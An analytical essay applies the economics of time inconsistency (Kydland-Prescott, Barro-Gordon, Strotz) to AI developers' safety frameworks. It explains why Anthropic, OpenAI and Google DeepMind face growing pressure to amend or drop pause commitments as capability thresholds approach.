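# Time inconsistency of AI safety commitments as capability thresholds approach

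## What developers promise, and who can change the promise

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it tests whether its models could help cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if the tests show that they could. Three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish one. The dangers covered include a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or one that could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The most important promises in these frameworks concern models that did not exist when the company made the promises.

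That timing creates a problem economists call time inconsistency. A plan that is best for someone when they make it may no longer be best for them when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. A company gives up little by promising to stop work on a dangerous model when no such model is near, but keeping the promise may mean giving up a great deal once the model exists, and the company can usually rewrite it. How serious the problem is depends partly on exactly what the company promised and who may change the text.

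Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. The idea came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks: the three above and those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

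Of the twelve companies, nine describe levels of model ability that call for new precautions, nine state conditions under which they would hold back a release, and eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model. All twelve allow for later changes to the text of their commitments.

California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws.

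### From the test to the consequence

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers duties under the framework once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) lays out the steps in unusual detail. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

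OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, with the right tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a high-level goal.

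Before OpenAI deploys a model that might reach a capability threshold, its staff run automated tests on it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have the ability being tested. The staff test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders.

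The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more testing, for example by human experts or an outside laboratory. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

If the group finds that a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI has promised three things: security controls around the model, safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, and safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale internally. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well each one works and an estimate of the remaining risk. The group may recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. If they are insufficient, OpenAI has promised not to deploy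 the model.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place earlier, while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans to release it. Until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". This is the strictest promise in the document, but in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. It wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

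Such duties begin at the threshold crossing, the date on which a developer says that a model has reached a threshold or that it cannot rule this out. A developer may make these two statements about one model on different dates. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold.

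Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets an alert threshold slightly before each one, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. The framework recommends a level of security for each threshold but leaves many other precautions unspecified, because the company says it cannot always foresee which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier. It may choose them only when a model reaches the level.

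Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI describes. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a different approach. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it intends to do as a company and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must match their precautions before continuing. Anthropic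 says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

### Who decides

Every stage of an if-then commitment calls for somebody's judgment, and at all three companies that somebody is mostly the company itself.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the thresholds | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Staff draft, Safety Advisory Group approves | Google, through no named body |
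| Runs the tests | Own staff, with outside parties as appropriate | Own staff, with outside testers in some cases | Own staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Judges the result | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or a delegate, on the group's advice | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Decides on amendments | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | CEO or a delegate, on the group's advice; board can reverse | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them |

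At OpenAI, the same person, the chief executive or a delegate, has the final say on releasing a model and, under the ordinary procedure, on changing the rules for releasing it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them if necessary.

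At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, but the board must approve it. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but does not need its consent. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the dangers of its models are acceptable. If that explanation relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Under the policy, the Trust can therefore block such a report but not an amendment removing its power to do so.

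Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends the new version to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name. The GovAI reviewer, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that an outsider cannot learn from the framework who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may well have a firm procedure, but because the framework doesn't disclose it, nobody outside can check an amendment against it.

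Outsiders have gained some access to the testing. In November 2026 OpenAI began what it calls embedded assessments, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The access appears much narrower than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but have no vote on the thresholds or the text of the policy.

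The companies also differ in how soon they tell the public about a change. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version, with a record of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for publishing changes. OpenAI also has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under the Californian law and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to this second document, presents material ones to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them within 30 days of the update.

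### Amendment, reinterpretation and breach

A developer that does not want to carry out a duty can amend its framework, reinterpret it, or breach it. An amendment is a published change to the framework's text. Many amendments add duties or clarify wording. A weakening is an amendment that removes a commitment or makes it narrower, less strict or more discretionary. Reinterpretation means reading an unchanged text so that a duty does not apply. A breach is a failure to carry out a duty that applies on any fair reading of the text.

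Small examples of each appear in Anthropic's (2026) version history of its policy. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. This was a trivial breach. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which was an amendment and, in the sense just given, a weakening. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The company had also replaced some test tasks named in the policy without first changing the policy, although an ambiguous clause could be read as requiring that. This case falls between reinterpretation and breach, and Anthropic listed it among the instances where it had not followed the letter of its rules. It judged that none of them had posed more than minimal risk.

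Outsiders can detect an amendment by comparing two versions of a policy, but a reinterpretation may leave no public trace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what its policy means, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about whether its framework covers a model. These interpretations can matter a great deal. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified that a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress referred to progress itself, not researchers' productivity. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a model could have crossed the threshold under one interpretation but not the other.

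Breaches come to light mainly through insiders. Anthropic lets employees report suspected violations anonymously and informs its board of these reports every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. OpenAI lets employees raise concerns under an internal policy and promises to investigate them.

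Some departures from the usual standard fit none of these headings because the text already permits them. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind may accept less security than it recommends for a threshold if, for example, its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. A company that uses such a clause and meets its conditions has kept its promise as written. Adding such a clause to a framework that lacked one would weaken the framework, even if the company never used it.

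## What time inconsistency is, and what it is not

A company that can rewrite its own safety framework is in much the same position as a government that can change its own policy. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a planner with good aims, sound information and complete freedom to choose can end up worse off than one who cannot change course.

### The flood plain

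*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built a house. Once houses are there, however, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. If people knew that the government would never build the levees, they would live somewhere else. But they know that if enough of them move in, the government will protect them. So unless a law forbids it, they build their houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

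Suppose the government tries to prevent this by announcing that it will never protect the plain. If people believe the announcement, this is the best policy, because the plain stays empty and nobody has to pay for levees. But once there are houses on the plain, the government will want to abandon the policy, since letting them flood would be worse than protecting them. It will want to do so because the settlers have already made their decision and the threat can no longer influence it, not because an unexpected storm has struck or the government's aims have changed.

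Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an inventor has produced something useful, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if the government always allowed copying, there would soon be few new inventions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) uses a tax on savings to explain the problem. Before people save, a government has good reason to promise a moderate tax, because a high one would discourage them. After they have saved, it can take everything without discouraging anybody, because the savings already exist. People who expect this save nothing. The government then has to raise all its money from wages, which leaves everyone worse off than the moderate tax would have.

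The general argument needs only two periods. The planner chooses a policy p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second, and other people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Their first decision, x₁, depends partly on what they expect p₂ to be. A planner who waits until the second period and then does what is best for society chooses p₂ so that

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0,

where S is the benefit to society. A planner who could fix p₂ at the start would add another term,

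(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)],

and set the whole sum to zero. The added term measures how the second-period policy affects what people do in the first period. On the flood plain, it is the effect of future levees on the decision to build a house. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a planner who chooses then leaves the term out. The two planners make the same choice only if the term is zero, either because people's earlier decisions do not depend on the later policy or because society has nothing to gain from a change in those decisions.

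Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and that the planner will choose in the same way later. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best plan at the start but fails this test. The planner does not have to be short-sighted, or "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it, because even a planner who weighs every future consequence will leave out an effect that lies in the past. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Complaints about government are easy to understand when the ruler is a greedy despot or when members of society want different things.

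The argument does require other people to foresee, at least roughly, how the planner will behave. Some idea of how the planner responds to circumstances is enough to change what they do beforehand.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules and give up discretion, the freedom to choose the best action at each moment. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, describe discretion as the kind of rule that guarantees nothing about the government's future behaviour. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, so that everyone would notice any departure, and wanted changing the rules to be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years.

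### Why freedom to choose can cost the planner

Robert Barro and David Gordon later put the argument into a model that a reader can solve by hand. In Barro and Gordon (1983), *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, a central bank picks the rate of inflation, π, after the public has formed an expectation, πe, and built it into wages and contracts. With one constant set to 1 for simplicity, the bank's loss is

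loss = π²/2 − b(π − πe).

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster and faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise by more than people expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper, firms hire more and unemployment falls. The number b, set to 2 here, measures how much the bank values this benefit.

By the time the bank chooses, πe is fixed. Raising inflation then adds to the loss at a rate of π through the first term and reduces it at a rate of 2 through the second. The loss therefore falls until inflation reaches 2, which is the bank's best choice whatever the public expects.

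| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes a promise of zero, and the bank breaks it | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A binding rule holds inflation at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank has discretion, and the public foresees its choice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The bank keeps a promise of zero that nobody believed | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If people believe the bank's promise of zero inflation, the bank does best by breaking it. It loses 2 from inflation of 2 but gains 4 from the surprise. However, people who understand the bank's incentives will expect inflation of 2 and settle their wages accordingly. The surprise and its benefit then disappear, while the loss from inflation remains. The bank ends up losing 2 because it was free to choose, whereas under a binding rule it would lose nothing.

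The bank also can't escape this problem simply by keeping its word. If the public expects inflation of 2 and the bank delivers zero, wages are too high for the prices firms can charge, unemployment rises, and the loss is 4. Once people disbelieve the promise, the bank therefore has a reason to deliver the inflation they expect. A stronger desire for surprise inflation makes the result worse. Under discretion the loss is b²/2, so doubling b to 4 raises it from 2 to 8, even though the public is no more surprised than before.

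*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as credible when others believe that its maker will keep it. By this definition, the broken promise in the table's first row would count as credible, although nothing bound the bank to keep it. Such belief can't last among people who understand the bank's incentives. They will believe a promise only if keeping it will be in the bank's interest when the time comes, or if a commitment device such as a law or an enforceable contract prevents the bank from breaking it.

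### A developer that drops its pause promise

The same pattern can arise at an AI company. Suppose a developer promises to pause if one of its models reaches a capability threshold. Because people believe the promise, safety researchers take jobs at the company, and legislators leave a compulsory pause out of a bill. This trust is worth 5 to the company on some scale. The pause would cost it 7 in lost business, and it values the reduction in risk at 4. Making the promise and then pausing is therefore worth 5 + 4 − 7 = 2, more than the 0 it would get by promising nothing.

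Two years later a model reaches the threshold, on the date the company had forecast and with the level of danger it had expected. By now the researchers work there and the legislature has passed the bill, so the company keeps the 5 whatever it does next. It would lose 7 by pausing and gain only 4 from the reduction in risk, so it drops the promise.

This is time inconsistency. If the researchers and legislators had foreseen that the company would drop its promise, they would have withheld their trust, and the company would have ended with 0 instead of the 2 it could have had with a promise it could not drop. How closely real thresholds follow this pattern depends on who relies on the promise and when.

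An outsider sees only that the company promised to pause and then did not. There are at least five explanations for that besides time inconsistency, and more than one may be true of the same company. The differences matter because a rule that would solve one problem may be useless against another or make it worse.

### Five other explanations

The company's preferences may have shifted as the date approached. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans how to spread their spending over many years and later reconsiders. Whether the person sticks to the plan depends on how they discount the future. If each year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by the same percentage, they will stick to it, however impatient they are. If a delay reduces the value much more when the benefit is near, the plan they make today will look wrong to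 them later, even if everything turns out as they expected. Strotz noticed that people who know this about themselves often accept a loss to restrict their own choices. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

Economists also call this time inconsistency, but its source is different. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that Strotz's inconsistency comes from preferences that change over time, while Kydland and Prescott's comes from other people's expectations, which limit what the planner can achieve. Someone alone on an island could have Strotz's problem but not Kydland and Prescott's.

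Suppose a developer's managers promise only themselves that they will pause development at a threshold, so nobody outside can rely on the promise. The pause would have an immediate cost of 10 and bring a benefit worth 15 a year later. The managers give a weight of 0.5 to anything one year away and 0.4 to anything two years away. A year before the threshold, the cost counts as 5 and the benefit as 6, so they resolve to pause. At the threshold, the cost counts as 10 and the benefit as 7.5, so they continue development. Had they discounted the future by a steady 20 per cent a year, they would have compared 8 with 9.6 a year before the threshold and 10 with 12 at the threshold, and they would have paused.

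Weakness of will is a failure to act on one's own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers have mostly studied single actions that people perform against their better judgment. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which tests the ordinary concept by experiment, also considers the philosopher Richard Holton's idea that weakness of will is revising a resolution too readily. The first idea clearly differs from time inconsistency, because Kydland and Prescott's planner acts on its best judgment at every step. Holton's idea is closer, because a company that drops a pause promise has revised a resolution, though whether it did so too readily depends on how good its reasons were.

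Suppose the developer's chief executive reads the test results and concludes that a pause is still best for the company. The launch team is waiting, everyone is excited, and the chief executive approves the next training run anyway. This is weakness of will, and a second signature or a week's delay might have prevented it. A time-inconsistent chief executive would approve the run even after a month of quiet reflection, and would be right to do so by the company's own aims.

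New information can also be an excellent reason for a planner to change course. Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside in a footnote, because a plan can specify in advance what to do in each circumstance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) likewise explains to general readers that a rule can prescribe different responses to different events, as long as it specifies them beforehand.

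Barro and Gordon show how to tell a response to news from time inconsistency. Suppose an inflation surprise is worth 1 in quiet years and 3 in emergencies, and the two kinds of year are equally common. The bank knows which kind of year it is when it sets inflation, but the public has to form its expectations earlier. The best rule sets inflation at −1 in quiet years and 1 in emergencies, while a bank with discretion chooses 1 and 3. Both policies raise inflation by 2 points in response to an emergency. But the bank with discretion also sets inflation 2 points higher than the rule does every year, and that constant excess is the effect of time inconsistency.

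In the developer's case, suppose a careful trial, run after the model has crossed the threshold, finds that novices with the model's help are no better at growing a dangerous pathogen than novices without it. If the company had known this at the start, it would never have promised to pause at that level of ability, and nobody who relied on the promise for their safety has lost anything. A well-written plan would have included this result as a reason to continue.

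Real cases are harder to judge, because a company can describe almost anything as a lesson. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that removed its implied promise to pause. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, presents the change mainly as a way to correct design flaws. He had not expected people to treat the policy as a set of hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise. He also found that it put great pressure on the company to judge its models to be below the capability thresholds, since the opposite judgment could have been extremely damaging to the company. How people treated the policy may well have been a discovery, but anyone could have predicted that a duty to pause would be expensive when it applied. Karnofsky also writes that he had thought from the beginning that one of the security goals was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon,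 and had hoped that the companies would eventually work something out. To that extent he had foreseen the difficulty the company met, which fits time inconsistency better than learning.

The trouble may be a collective action problem between companies, in which each would be better off if they all held back, but none wants to hold back alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. If it is high, a race cannot be an equilibrium, but there can be a "pacing" equilibrium, in which firms that are level wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate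 risk, either can be an equilibrium, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

In that middle range, a firm that expects its rival to pace never has a reason to do otherwise, so a promise to pace together would be time-consistent. The firms' problem is to coordinate on the better equilibrium. Commitment becomes valuable again if they can hide their progress, because a firm that develops in secret can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal what they have built internally.

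Suppose a developer drops its pause promise because a rival has refused to pause. If it would have kept the promise had every rival been certain to pause too, it faces a collective action problem. A stricter promise from that company alone would only have left it further behind, but a joint agreement might have worked. A time-inconsistent developer would keep developing even if its rivals were certain to pause, because it has already benefited from being trusted. Karnofsky doubts that the present race is a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the situation is more like Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, in which at least some firms see so little danger that pacing cannot last.

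Finally, the company may never have meant to pause. Karnofsky considers a company that has little interest in reducing risk and made its commitment to look good, and expects it to abandon the commitment once it would clearly constrain the company. In the inflation model, the equivalent is a bank that is sure it can fool the public. That bank would plan from the outset to announce zero inflation and deliver 2, and its plan would be consistent because it would then do what it had planned. A time-inconsistent bank knows that it cannot fool people for long, so it sincerely wants to deliver zero and would welcome a rule that forced it to.

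One could test a developer's sincerity by offering it, when it promises to pause, a contract under which it forfeits a large sum if it fails to do so. A company that understood its own time inconsistency would have reason to sign, because the contract would make people believe the promise, while a company that never meant to pause would refuse. The test is imperfect, since sincere companies might refuse too. Strotz observed that people uncertain about the future will give something up to keep their options open, and he thought this was why they do not bind themselves more often.

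### When reputation can sustain a promise

A planner that will need people's trust again has a reason to keep its word even without a commitment device. Barro and Gordon model this by having the bank and the public interact every year. The public trusts the bank's announcement if last year's inflation matched what people expected. If the bank breaks a promise, people expect the discretionary rate of 2 the next year, then trust the bank again.

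In the example with b equal to 2, breaking a promise of zero improves the bank's result by 2 this year, from 0 to −2. It then costs the bank 2 next year, when inflation is 2 and surprises nobody. Because the bank cares a little less about next year than about this one, the gain outweighs the penalty, and a promise of zero inflation doesn't hold. A less ambitious promise does. The lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise is

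2 × (1 − q)/(1 + q),

where q is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If q is 0.9, the bank can promise inflation of about 0.1. If q is 0.5, it can promise no less than about 0.67. A bank that cared nothing for the future would be back at 2.

Reputation supports a promise more strongly when the public remembers a broken one for longer. If people never trusted the bank again after a broken promise, the bank would lose 2 in every later year, and a promise of zero inflation would hold for any q of at least one half. Barro and Gordon found no satisfactory way to determine how long a loss of reputation lasts, so their model shows that reputation can support a promise but not how much it supports a particular one.

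The reaction to Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 resembled the public's reaction in the model. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary written soon afterwards, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety but to do little that would interfere with its business plans, which is roughly what the model's public expects of a bank with discretion. Some went further and dismissed the safety commitments of AI companies in general. That makes reputation a weaker incentive, because if people trust every company less, the one that broke its promise is at no disadvantage to its rivals. A company also can't lose the trust of people who never trusted it. The commentary quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that he had never given the policy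 any credence.

Reputation works badly for a promise that falls due only once. Barro and Gordon point out that their mechanism fails if everyone knows which year will be the last. The bank can't be penalized for breaking a promise in that year, so the public expects it to do so. The bank then has no trust to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The model avoids this by having no fixed end. A chance that the game will stop in any given year has the same effect as a lower q.

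Barro and Gordon note that reputation can sometimes keep a planner to its promises even when the end date is known, if people are unsure what kind of planner they are dealing with. Each kept promise is then some evidence that the planner is trustworthy, so even an untrustworthy planner has a reason to keep its promises for a while. This makes the early promises more likely to be kept, but it makes the record less informative about the last one. A company that has kept easy promises for years may be trustworthy, or it may have found it worthwhile to look trustworthy, and the two records can be identical until a promise that is hard to keep falls due.

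A promise is harder to keep when the stakes are unusually high. Suppose b is 10 in one exceptional year and 2 in every other year. If the public believes a promise of zero inflation in the exceptional year, the bank does best that year by breaking it with inflation of 10. It gains 100 from the surprise and loses 50 from the inflation, a net gain of 50. Even if nobody ever trusts the bank again, it loses only 2 in each later year. The bank will therefore keep its promise only if q is at least 25/26, or about 0.96. In an ordinary year, a q of 0.5 would be enough, even if breaking the promise also meant losing the public's trust forever.

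A promise to pause at the most dangerous level of capability has something in common with the case of that exceptional year. The company may face the decision only once, when the lead is worth more than ever, and its managers may believe that whoever is ahead then will have little need for anyone's trust afterwards. Breaking the promise would still harm the company, because it will have other promises to make, staff to keep and regulators to deal with. But if those dealings are worth about as much as in any other year, they may not outweigh what the company would gain by carrying on.

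## Why pressure to amend should peak near a threshold

A developer can weaken its safety framework in any month of the year, so it would be useful to know when it is most likely to try. The argument for expecting this near a threshold has four premises:

1. The promise brings most of its benefits early, in the form of trust, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation.
2. Its cost falls late, and rises with the developer's revenue, its investments and the strength of its rivals.
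3. The developer can amend the promise.
4. When the promise falls due, amending it costs the developer less than complying.

While the threshold is remote, the developer may never have to act on its promise, so it gains little by amending the promise. As the threshold approaches, the developer is more likely to have to act, the burden of doing so grows, and it has already received most of the benefits of making the promise. The pressure should ease once the threshold has passed. By then the developer has either dropped the duty or built the safeguards, and keeping safeguards is usually cheaper than building them. GovAI noted that when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, it did not lower any of its existing protections.

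### The benefits come first

A promise starts to influence people as soon as they believe it. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would make its staff treat safeguards as conditions for launching a model, and that rivals and legislators would copy it. Its two main rivals had their own frameworks by May 2024, a year before Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in its policy.

The policy also won individuals' trust. One reader who replied to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy would stop the company from giving in to later pressure. The website The State of AI recounts a *Wall Street Journal* interview with a recruit who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

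Lighter regulation is the least certain of the benefits. The frameworks became a model for new laws, so they did not prevent legislation. Still, Karnofsky thinks no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Legislators might have demanded more if the companies had promised nothing, but there is no way to check.

One objection is that the benefits of a commitment continue, since a company will need people's trust again. Some benefits even come mainly near the threshold. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) if the policy had not set a standard for the staff to meet.

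But only future benefits can give a company a reason to keep a promise, and it may be able to get many of them without the promise. Karnofsky thinks the policy motivated people inside Anthropic mostly because everyone knew that the leadership had publicly declared a goal. He is fairly optimistic that goals will also work without the threat of a pause. If he is right, a developer can drop its promise to pause and lose little of the internal benefit.

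### The cost comes later and grows

If-then commitments deliberately postpone expensive precautions until a model reaches a capability threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a way to avoid requiring them for harmless models. The delay also means that keeping the promise requires almost nothing of a developer before then.

By that time the company may have changed a lot. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first policy in September 2023, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on its plans to sell shares. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* puts its value at $965 billion at its latest funding round, about 240 times as much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months, and commitments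 to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. These figures don't measure what a pause would cost, since a company that stopped developing new models could keep selling its old ones. But customers would start to leave for newer models elsewhere, and the company would presumably still owe for the computing.

A company loses more by pausing when it has rivals. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company puts AI that improves AI at the centre of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its competitors without such AI. A pause at a threshold for automated AI research would suspend that plan just as it started to work.

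The safeguards also become harder to build at higher safety levels. Anthropic says it could meet its third level alone and at a reasonable cost. Most people took the next levels to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting use of the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

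Yet a larger company also has more to lose from a disaster. In their model of two racing firms, Fudenberg and Koh assume a profit formula in which size cancels out. A firm ten times as profitable would gain ten times as much by pressing on and lose ten times as much in a disaster. Its behaviour depends instead on how far the leading model has run ahead of safety research and how far apart the two firms are. For whole societies, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety, because people who already have plenty gain less from having more and still want to stay alive. Under the best policy, the risk of catastrophe can therefore rise with growth at first and later fall.

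This second result applies poorly to companies. It assumes a society that chooses the best policy for itself and bears the whole loss if it chooses badly, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would have no stake in the company that caused it. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is harder to dismiss, because it means growing revenue need not increase the pressure. The second premise is safer if it rests on rivals and the difficulty of the safeguards, both of which can raise the cost of complying without increasing what the company would lose in a disaster.

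### The company can change the text

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading developers, and rates the design of the voluntary commitments weakest. The companies revise these commitments alone, and no body requires them to justify their safety decisions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. A new version does not necessarily weaken the policy, but five in under five months show that Anthropic can change the text when it wants to.

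Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. He began to push for the third version in February 2025, and it took a year of what he calls long and effortful work. A process this slow could well stop a company from hastily amending a commitment in the week it crosses a threshold, but it protects much less against a company that sees the threshold coming. If an amendment takes a year and the threshold may be two years away, the company has a reason to start soon.

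### Amending costs less than complying

Nobody has measured how much a company is harmed by amending its framework, but some reactions suggest that the harm can be modest. GovAI compared three options open to Anthropic: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper but invoke an escape clause that allowed it to continue if competitors were less careful, or drop the promise and openly explain why. GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first, largely because they thought it made the release of a dangerous model more likely. On reflection they preferred the third option, since they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and such low expectations reduce the harm an amendment does to the company.

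A company faces even less criticism for weakening a commitment if few people notice the change. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of frameworks with the explanations the companies gave. It records that Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete model weights. The company's announcement explained why it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the study, and that some changes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned that the original wording was a mistake or had changed only the public document and not their practice. A company faces less criticism for a weakening that it can plausibly describe as a lesson learned.

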